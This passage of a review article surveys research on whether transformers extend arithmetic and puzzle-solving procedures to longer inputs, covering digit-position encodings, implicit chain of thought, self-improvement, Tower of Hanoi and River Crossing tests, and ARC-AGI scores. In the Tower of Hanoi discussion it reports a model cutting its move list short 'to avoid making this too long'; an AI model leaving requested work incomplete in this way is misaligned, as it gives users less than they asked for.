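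The million-step run is consistent with the propositions in "Faith and Fate". Errors would still compound, but under the formula's assumptions voting reduces the error rate per step from about one in a thousand to about one in a billion. The model itself also did not have to extend a method to longer problems, because the prompt supplied the strategy and the program kept track of the position. Each call solved a small problem of the same kind. The bracket-evaluating network of Ito and colleagues relied on a similar division of labour.

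The size of the subproblems matters because if each call had to produce m moves, two answers would count as the same vote only if all m moves matched, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with m. *LEAD* (2026), which tests models on long algorithmic puzzles, also concludes that stable execution requires splitting up the task, because larger models' errors still compound even though they make fewer per step.

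Many tasks are not already divided into steps. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini split multiplication problems into smaller ones, and used voting to choose both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems that multiplied two 5-digit numbers and about 95% of those that multiplied two 6-digit numbers. It is still unknown whether models can find suitable ways to split less regular tasks.

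## Training transformers on arithmetic that extends to longer numbers

Column addition breaks a sum into small steps, each of which adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. There are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible steps, and even a training set of short sums can contain them all. A transformer that learned this procedure could add numbers of any length, but transformers trained in the ordinary way usually fail on sums just longer than those they trained on. By 2024 researchers had largely fixed this for addition, mostly by changing how they present the numbers, but multiplication has been harder.

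### Lining up digits and carrying

A transformer receives a sum as a single line of symbols. When both numbers have n digits, each digit of the first stands n + 1 places before its partner in the second. Training on sums of up to 10 digits therefore covers distances of up to 11, but adding two 11-digit numbers requires a distance of 12. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind RASP-L) examined the errors that such networks made on 11-digit sums. The networks often added a digit next to the correct one. When the researchers wrote each pair of matching digits side by side, the networks instead put their results in places next to the correct ones in the answer.

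Carrying is difficult because a language model normally writes the leading digit first. 555 + 444 is 999, but 555 + 445 is 1000, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the inputs. Such cases are rare in short sums. A column passes on whatever carry it receives only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens a tenth of the time with random digits. A network that used only the next three columns to determine each carry would have too little information in about 0.7% of 10-digit sums and about 8% of 100-digit sums.

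Researchers avoid this problem by having the model write the answer backwards. For 653 + 49 = 702, it writes 2, 0, 7:

1. 3 + 9 = 12, so it writes 2.
2. 5 + 4 and the carry make 10, so it writes 0.
3. 6 and the carry make 7, so it writes 7.

The carries never appear in the text, but the model can work them out. At the third step, the tens digits 5 and 4 add up to 9, yet the answer has a 0 in that column. A carry must have brought the sum to 10, so there is also a carry into the next column. This means each digit of the answer depends on at most five digits already in the text: two in its own column, two in the column before, and the last digit written.

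Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, found that one attention head in a trained one-layer transformer attended mainly to the two digits of the current column, and another to the three digits that reveal the carry.

### Giving matching digits the same label

Reversing the digits lets the network add starting from the units, but it still has to find the right digits to add at each step. Index hints help by putting a letter before each digit to mark its place, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes "a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1". The network can then match digits that follow the same letter.

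Zhou and colleagues combined index hints with reversed digits, randomised positions and an encoding called FIRE. FIRE learns how attention should depend on the distance between two positions, and it scales this distance by the length of the text so far. The scaled distance always lies between 0 and 1, even for sums longer than those in training. With this combination, a transformer trained on sums of up to 40 digits solved more than 98% of 100-digit sums. Without the index hints, no encoding the team tried generalised to longer sums.

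Index hints double the length of the text, and the model has to write the letters as well as the digits. In May 2024, two groups put the same information into the position labels instead. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abacus embeddings, which number the digits within each number. The digits are written units first, so all the units digits share one label, all the tens digits share the next, and so on. During training, the count starts at a random value between 1 and 100. Training on numbers of up to 20 digits therefore covers labels up to about 120, and the trained networks could add numbers of up to about 120 digits.

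In position coupling, Cho and colleagues keep the inputs in their usual order and reverse only the answer. For 653 + 49, they pad 49 to 049 and write the answer as 2070, with an extra zero for a possible carry. The units digits 3, 9 and 2 might all get label 8, the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 label 7, and the hundreds digits 6, 0 and 7 label 6. Here too, the starting value is random in training.

| Method | Longest training numbers | Test numbers | Whole answers correct | Runs behind the figure |
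|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints and FIRE | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% | best of 10 |
| Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | 100 digits | up to 99% | mean of 3 |
| Position coupling | 30 digits | 200 digits | over 95% | median of 8 |

In the last column, the first result looks better than a typical run would. Cho and colleagues also gained some advantage by using a test length to choose which version of the network to keep. Within each run, they kept the one with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums.

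For a one-layer transformer, the labels change what the network can represent. Without any positional information it cannot tell 12 + 34 from 21 + 43 when it starts its answer, and Cho and colleagues calculated that it could solve at most 0.13% of 5-digit sums. With coupled labels, they constructed a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that adds numbers of up to

$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

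digits, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. At d = 57 the limit is already over a million digits.

Deeper networks can do anything this small one can, yet six-layer networks generalised slightly less well to long sums than networks with one to five layers. Cho and colleagues suspect that the extra layers made it easier to learn a shortcut during training.

Place-value labels help transformers with longer numbers but not with longer lists of numbers. McLeish and colleagues also trained transformers to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. Replacing FIRE with Abacus embeddings raised accuracy from 55% to 69% on numbers of up to 30 digits, but lowered it from 21% to 10% on lists of up to 30 numbers.

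### The effect of the random seed

Zhou and colleagues trained ten networks on the same sums in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. All ten reached a training loss close to zero and made no errors at the trained lengths. According to McLeish and colleagues, their accuracy on longer sums ranged from near-perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits. Changing the order of the training data while keeping the initial weights could make a similar difference. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during a single run, while accuracy on short sums stayed the same.

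Training on longer sums had a clearer effect. Networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits did not generalise to longer ones, while those trained on up to 20, 30 and 40 digits generalised to about 25, 45 and 100 digits respectively. Larger networks were not more reliable. One with 5 million parameters solved 80% of 100-digit sums, more than one with 268 million.

Excluding two runs that got almost no long sums right, over 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, and carries did not make errors more likely. These errors look like mistakes in applying the right rule. If errors are independent, 98% accuracy at 100 digits means about one wrong digit in 5,000. The two failed runs had evidently learned a different rule from the same data.

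McLeish and colleagues found their own results consistent enough to report averages. This suggests that finding the right digits was the part most sensitive to chance, but three runs are too few to establish it.

### Why multiplication is harder

Write the digits of two numbers from the units upwards as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. The total in column k is

$$t_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{t_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

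where the second term is the carry (zero for the units column), and the answer's digit is the last digit of t_k. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the product is 408.

In long multiplication, a column can contain up to four products when both numbers have 4 digits and up to 20 when both have 20 digits. Longer numbers therefore require larger steps as well as more steps, and training on short numbers cannot cover all of these. The carry is also harder to recover from the answer's digits. In a 4-by-4-digit product, the carry into the middle column can be as large as 26. A 0 in the answer might come from a total of 10, 20 or 30, so the network has to keep track of a running total that it never writes down.

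If the second factor always has two digits, no column in long multiplication contains more than two products. Cho and colleagues trained networks on such problems with first factors of up to 40 digits. Networks with position coupling and at least two layers generalised to longer first factors. One-layer networks failed even at the trained lengths.

Cho and three of the same colleagues added a scratchpad and a third level of labels so that both factors could grow. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) reports substantial generalisation to longer factors. The scratchpad alone was not enough in a related task, adding many numbers at once. Networks that had the same scratchpad but used FIRE or no positional encoding failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits. GPT-3's failure after scratchpad training may likewise have come partly from trouble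 finding the right digits.

Abacus embeddings also made looped transformers nearly perfect at multiplying numbers of up to 15 digits. The training data covered the same lengths, so this result doesn't show whether the networks can multiply longer numbers.

### Removing the written steps

A model can also learn to multiply by first writing out the steps and then doing without them. In the 2023 paper *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained one network to imitate the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. They wanted to reduce computation, since writing out the steps of a single five-digit multiplication took 70 intermediate tokens.

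Deng, Choi and Shieber replaced this with a simpler procedure in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). The model first learns to write the full working, such as "48 + 360" before the answer to 12 × 34. The researchers then delete a few tokens from the start of the working and continue training, and repeat this until only the question and answer remain. At each stage the model has to calculate a little more internally, but it keeps most of the method it learned in the previous stage.

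Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, used this procedure to find out what networks fail to learn in ordinary training. They trained two-layer transformers on 80,800 products of two 4-digit numbers. The network solved every test problem when they gradually removed the steps during training. The same architecture trained only on questions and answers solved about 1%, although it got 81% of individual digits right. A 12-layer network did no better.

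The team changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer, to see which input digits each network used. The middle digits of the successful network's answer responded to all the input digits they depend on, while the other network's did not respond to many of them. The team could also read the running totals t_k far more accurately from the successful network's internal values than from the other's.

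They traced how the successful network does this. As the network processes the problem, attention heads in the first layer pick out pairs of digits and store information about their products at various positions. To produce each digit of the answer, the second layer collects the products for that column from those positions. The other network learned the outer digits of the answer and then stopped improving, with four middle digits still wrong.

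Bai and colleagues then fixed ordinary training by adding an auxiliary loss that trains attention heads in the second layer to predict t_k at each digit of the answer. The network now solved 99% of the problems, although its training data still contained no written working.

Two layers are therefore enough to represent 4-by-4-digit multiplication. The ordinary network also failed on its own training examples, so its problem was optimisation, not generalisation. GPT2-small, however, did learn products of this size. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, as 80,800 examples cover about 0.1% of the 81 million possible pairs of 4-digit numbers.

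All the test problems also had two 4-digit factors, so the excellent results from gradual removal and the auxiliary loss show finite-sample generalisation but give no evidence about 5-digit factors.

### Letting a model label harder problems

A model's own answers can supply training data for larger problems. Lee and colleagues describe such a procedure in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025):

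1. Train a transformer on correctly answered problems up to a certain size.
2. Have it answer slightly larger problems.
3. Discard doubtful answers, judging by their length and by majority vote.
4. Train on the remaining answers as well, then return to step 2 with still larger problems.

The procedure uses a standard transformer and worked on arithmetic, string manipulation and mazes. Progress could be exponential, and pretrained models advanced faster. For example, if each round increases the maximum length by half, a model goes from 20 digits to about 100 in four rounds, while adding one digit per round would take 80 rounds.

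The main danger is what Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche, in which wrong answers enter the training data and lead the model to produce more of them. Errors can compound over rounds just as they do over steps, and filtering reduces the error rate per round. Checking length can catch answers that stop too early, a common mistake on long problems, and a majority vote can remove random errors, but neither removes a mistake that the model makes consistently.

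Whether this is OOD generalisation depends on which training set is meant. The final model has trained on long problems, so they are no longer out of distribution for it. But nobody gave it the correct answers to those problems, so the answers had to come from the original short examples, the filters and the network's inductive bias. The procedure as a whole therefore does extend a rule beyond the labelled data.

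It does this through many small extensions, and the network has to make the first one unaided. A network that had learned "parity of the first 40 symbols" would mislabel half the strings of length 41, and taking a vote among copies of it would give the same wrong answers. The addition networks that Zhou and colleagues trained on up to 10 digits could not have reliably labelled 11-digit sums, whereas those trained on up to 20 could have labelled sums a few digits longer.

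### Scores of current language models

Large language models have the same two difficulties with addition as small transformers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits. Every model without code execution fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew.

An error counted as misalignment if the answer began like the sum of the two numbers with one of them shifted sideways. It counted as a close carry error if the model carried from a column that adds up to 9 or failed to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together, these two kinds accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, and its tokeniser groups digits in threes. The close carry errors were consistent with a fixed,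 independent chance of error at each close carry, which is the simplest form of the compounding argument.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reported in April that frontier models scored above 50% on multiplication of numbers with up to 8 digits, and that every model failed at 15 digits. Scores at the end of October were much higher. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of 2- to 20-digit numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 4% on 4-digit products.

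The two tests may have allowed different amounts of written reasoning, so progress in the models may not explain the whole gap. Mohsenvand also used only 20 problems of each length, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%. The errors on long sums suggest that the models worked out at least those sums in text rather than by running a program, which would have added the numbers exactly.

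Five other models in the same comparison, all open-weight, still struggled. They solved between 149 and 199 problems, and mostly failed by reaching the limit of 32,768 tokens before they finished. Small models that must answer without written steps do much worse. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five such models, with roughly one to three billion parameters, on products of up to 3 by 4 digits. Overall accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%.

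When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Bai and colleagues had found that their successful network clearly separated even and odd digits in its internal values. But this pattern of errors was much weaker or absent in the other models that Bolton and colleagues tested, so it is probably not a general feature of how transformers multiply.

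A model with tools can leave the calculation to a program. It then has to decide when to call the program and pass numbers accurately, which is easier than doing a long calculation itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on the long sums of Bie and colleagues when it could execute code, usually by writing a short Python script. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result incorrectly.

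Commercial models that multiply two 20-digit numbers correctly must have some working procedure, because there are about 8 × 10³⁹ such pairs and the models cannot have memorised the answers. This does not establish length generalisation, because outsiders do not know whether the training data included problems of that size.

### Knowledge, training signal and data

Reversed digits, index hints and place-value labels all give the model knowledge of the task. Cho and colleagues say they deliberately chose tasks with an explicit structure. They leave open how to design such labels when the structure is hidden, as in ordinary language. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distant connections that Bai and colleagues found come from writing the problem in a single line. When the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional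 grid, each step needs only nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough.

Mohsenvand's own system supplies even more. A small language model sees three cells of a worksheet at a time and returns a digit, a carry and the next operation, while a conventional program moves the view and writes down the results. Only 2,446 different views are possible. Mohsenvand tested them all and proved that, if the surrounding program is correct, a model that answers correctly on every view is exact on inputs of any length. He also proved that this guarantee no longer holds if a step can read the earlier steps, as in a chain of thought, because a model could then pass any finite set of tests and still fail on a longer run. The guarantee depends on never giving the network an unfamiliar input, so the program is the part that handles longer numbers.

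Gradually removing the worked steps and adding an auxiliary loss both change the training signal but not the final task. Their success therefore showed that ordinary training had missed a solution the network could learn. Both methods still need someone who knows how to do the calculation to write the worked examples or the formula for the running total.

Training on longer sums and self-improvement both widen the range of the training data. Abacus embeddings and position coupling use random starting labels, which widen the range of position labels seen in training without making the numbers longer. Self-improvement needs no description of the algorithm, so it is the most promising of these methods for tasks where nobody can supply one. It needs a way to rank problems by difficulty and filters that catch most mistakes, which are both much easier to provide for arithmetic than for open-ended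 work.

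## Logic puzzles and Towers of Hanoi given to reasoning models

Between the multiplication failures of 2023 and the high scores of late 2026, developers introduced reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers usually train them to do this by reinforcement learning. Multiplication follows a fixed procedure, but in a logic puzzle the solver must also work out which step to take next. Reasoning models can solve much larger puzzles than the models of 2023 could, but in tests in 2025 their accuracy still fell to almost zero on large enough puzzles.

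### Larger versions of Einstein's puzzle

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with "Faith and Fate", returned to Einstein's puzzle, which GPT-3 and GPT-4 had failed to solve at larger sizes. Its 1,000 puzzles have 2 to 6 houses and 2 to 6 attributes, with 40 puzzles for each of the 25 sizes. To make each puzzle, a program filled in a random table, listed clues that were true of it, and then removed clues one by one as long as the remaining clues still fitted only that table.

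One of the two measures of puzzle difficulty is the size of the search space, which is the number of tables possible before the solver reads any clues. With N houses, the values of each attribute can be arranged in N! ways, so M attributes give (N!)^M tables. A 3-by-3 puzzle has 216 possible tables, a puzzle with 4 houses and 5 attributes has about 8 million, and a 6-by-6 puzzle has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

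The other measure is the number of conflicts that Z3, a standard program for solving logic problems, runs into while solving the puzzle. A conflict is a contradiction that forces the program to undo a guess. A puzzle with no conflicts usually needs only straightforward deduction, however large it is.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, by size of search space. Every cell of the answer had to be right.

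| Model | All | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (reasoning) | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 12.8 | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
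| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, any of 128 answers right | 69.1 | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 |

Making a model larger helped on small and medium puzzles but hardly helped on puzzles with more than a million possible tables. The reasoning models did far better on these largest puzzles, although o1's figures are slightly inflated because Lin and colleagues ran it three times and kept the best result.

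GPT-4o could evidently produce correct solutions to many puzzles without reliably recognising them. When it answered each puzzle in the second-largest group 128 times, at least one answer was right for 49% of the puzzles, but a majority vote solved only 7.5%. Because each puzzle has exactly one solution, a short program could pick out a correct answer from the 128 by testing each against the clues. Asking GPT-4o to check its own work raised its overall score from 31.7% to 33.0%, and asking a second time lowered it to 32.1%.

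Longer reasoning worked better. An early version of o1 wrote about 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle, ten times as many as GPT-4o. It wrote roughly 400 tokens per conflict on puzzles with up to 20 conflicts, but the number of tokens levelled off beyond 30 conflicts. The puzzles are NP-complete, so solutions are easy to check, but no known method finds them quickly for every large puzzle. A solver whose working stops growing will therefore fail on hard enough puzzles even if its method is correct, so the fall in accuracy does not by itself indicate that training selected a wrong rule.

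### Apple's four puzzles

A failure is easier to interpret if the puzzle has a known solution method and a simulator can check every move. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles of this kind at Apple:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
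| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one free space, moving only forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | roughly proportional to n |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its underlying design. It also tested o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and most could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

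On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were clearly ahead on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored zero or close to it on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks, which require 127 and 255 moves. On River Crossing, most models failed with only three pairs.

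The models reasoned at greater length as the puzzles grew, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed they began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The decline was strongest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues take it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning models scale.

In a further test, they included an algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt. Accuracy hardly improved and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They conclude that the models have trouble carrying out the steps of a method as well as finding one.

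The prompts weaken this conclusion. The algorithm for Checker Jumping tries every possible move and backs up whenever it gets stuck, so the model still has to search for the right move. The Hanoi algorithm specifies every move but is awkward to follow by hand. To move 8 disks, it first moves 7 out of the way, which means first moving 6, and so on, and the model has to remember where it is in each of these nested tasks. The strategy in the million-step run by Meyerson and colleagues required only the current position and the previous move.

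### Room for the answer

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) disputed most of these findings. The AI model Claude Opus wrote most of the text, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen later said the paper was a joke full of errors. Several of its objections are still worth examining.

One explanation for the failures is that the models ran out of space. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, and the limit was 64,000. Failures with 13 or more disks are therefore meaningless, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them from a revised version of their paper. But a solution for 8 disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapses well below the limit, and suggests instead that the models cut their answers short when they still had room to continue. In one output he cites, the model stopped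 listing moves "to avoid making this too long".

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the mistakes come too early to be explained by a lack of space. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around the 40th or 50th of 255 moves, and with 10 disks around the 100th of 1,023. Abbreviating the list would not explain an illegal move in the middle of it. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested the Tower of Hanoi, with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached that limit, so lack of space was not the main cause of failure there either.

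Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, avoided the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. They made ten attempts at each size, and the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns, problems began at 4 disks, and the pair often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

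They infer that the difficulty comes from the puzzle rather than the length of the output. However, errors could still compound in their procedure, because every stage had to succeed. A weaker model later completed 20 disks when it was given a strategy and each move was put to a vote, but their procedure included neither.

The models may have reasoned less on large Hanoi puzzles because they were cutting their answers short. But Shojaee and colleagues found the same decline in most of their experiments, and some of the other puzzles have short solutions. The reason for the decline on those puzzles remains unclear.

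### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen also objected, correctly, that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has a solution for up to five pairs and none for six or more. Shojaee and colleagues originally counted the impossible cases as failures. They now report only cases with fewer than six pairs, and note that most models had already failed at three.

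Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases and got very different results. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It succeeded least often, and used the most tokens, on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

A puzzle with 100 pairs is long but easy if the boat holds four. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, so everyone stays with their own agent and no rule is broken. Repeating this takes 197 crossings, which matches the roughly 200 moves in the study. With a boat for three, two complete pairs cannot travel together, and the solver has to plan ahead.

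Gemini also had little difficulty with three pairs and a two-person boat, the case on which most of Apple's models failed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used a different model from Apple's, so better training may explain Gemini's success just as well as any flaw in the original test.

Lawsen points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles. The Apple results support this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the 31-move Hanoi puzzle but failed on the 11-move River Crossing. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that how well a network can learn such puzzles depends on how the solution grows, how local the effects of a move are, and how many moves are available.

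The instructions also affect how hard a puzzle is. According to Lawsen, the original Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than one that is merely valid, although the simulator accepted any valid solution. The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence that reaches the goal.

### One wrong move fails the whole answer

Lawsen also objects to the scoring, under which a single illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. On this view, the compounding argument from "Faith and Fate" becomes a defence of the models, because a score of zero would reflect occasional slips by a model that knows the method.

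A constant error rate per move does not fit the Apple results very well. If the first error comes after about 50 to 100 moves, the error rate is roughly 1% to 2% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, between 53% and 73% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on it, so its error rate must have been higher on the larger puzzles. Claude was also erratic, sometimes going wrong before the 50th move with 12 disks but making more than 100 correct moves with 10.

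*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) kept the puzzle at 10 disks and varied how many of the solution's first moves models had to write. The disks were numbered randomly so that models could not recite a memorised list of moves. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted an error model in which small random errors accumulate. The same error model fitted results on the list task from "Faith and Fate", even though the prompt gave the algorithm in detail.

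The two findings are compatible, since slips may accumulate at a fairly steady rate within a puzzle of one size while that rate rises with the number of disks. The accumulation is a failure of execution. The rate could rise because larger positions are harder to keep track of or because the models have learned a method that works less well on them, and the accuracy curves don't show which explanation is right.

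Random sampling, a possible cause of errors in the 2023 tests, contributed little to the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token. It then solved none of the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, compared with 18.2% with sampling. The difference was larger in Blocks World, where accuracy with 4 blocks fell from 44.1% to close to zero.

### Programs in place of moves

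Lawsen asked models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves. Several, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the Apple study had also tested, were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials to estimate their accuracy precisely.

He takes this as proof that the models understand the method. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the program probably appears in the training data, so writing it reveals little about reasoning. Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, and the program is the same for 3 disks as for 15. The result does show that the models had a general rule for the puzzle, since they could state one that works for any number of disks, but they could not reliably carry it out in text.

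Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, questions whether that limitation matters. He sees no reason to judge a language model without its tools, since everyday chatbots can run code. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict what an AI system can do, but testing whether the network itself extends a procedure to longer inputs still requires taking the tools away.

### Later puzzle tests

Researchers still found such limits in 2026, mostly with models from the previous year. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gave nine puzzles of adjustable size to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2. It reports a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi once solutions become too long for a model to track the position. *LEAD* gave models the optimal strategies for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and had them write out each move and the resulting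 position. Errors still compounded, even though this tests execution more cleanly than Apple's prompts did.

These experiments don't show at what puzzle size accuracy collapses for the models of late 2026. Recent gains in long multiplication suggest that the collapse now happens on larger puzzles. Even if accuracy didn't collapse at any practical size, it would still be unclear whether the models had extended a rule or trained on larger puzzles.

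### Tasks designed to be unfamiliar

ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, addresses that question more directly by testing solvers on unfamiliar tasks. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from task to task, so a solver cannot simply learn one in advance.

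According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two people without special expertise. The organisers base the main scores only on unpublished tasks, to limit the risk that models have trained on them.

OpenAI's o3, a leading reasoning model at the time, scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. According to ARC Prize, the best entry in that year's public competition, which limited computing power, reached 24%. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%.

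ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. These results from ARC Prize, in per cent, show how little a high score on the grids revealed about the games:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
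|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8 | 100.0 |

Part of the difference in the last column comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long histories. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

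The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore points out that the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% uses scores from two different tests.

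The harness affects what we can conclude about generalisation from a score. Astra had the same parameters in both tests, so many of its failures with the Standard harness came from losing track of its earlier work rather than from an inability to infer the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model needs almost no record of its earlier moves, but in an unfamiliar game that record is its only evidence of the rules.

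François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects software built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By this standard, the 99.9% is a legitimate result for the model together with its memory system.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, so it did not win by trying everything. The human figures come from tests with about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but adds that the games are closed and predictable in ways the real world is not.

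### The missing training data

Calling any of these successes out-of-distribution generalisation requires knowing what the model trained on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training data of their leading models, so nobody outside these companies can determine how much a test task differs from the training examples.

Keeping the test tasks secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer who knows the format can still generate thousands of similar games and train on those. Success on the hidden games would then be finite-sample generalisation within a broad distribution of games, which would be impressive and useful but would not show how the model performs outside that distribution. The rise from under 1% to almost 100% within months could come from a better ability to learn new rules, from training on similar games, or from both.

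Failures are just as hard to interpret. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models they tested did badly on River Crossing because large examples are rare on the web. They acknowledge that they cannot judge which puzzles are hard for a model without knowing its training data. A model that collapses at 8 disks might likewise have been trained only on smaller puzzles, or it might be making errors on a task it was trained on at every size.

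Outsiders can sometimes find indirect evidence of what a model was trained on. Shojaee and colleagues compared results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 edition, but the models did worse, which suggests that the older problems, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Random disk numbers also help test for memorisation, because they make a memorised list of moves useless, but they don't show whether the model had practised the underlying method on puzzles of the same size. To find that out, researchers need models whose training data they control.

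## New combinations of familiar parts when the training data are known

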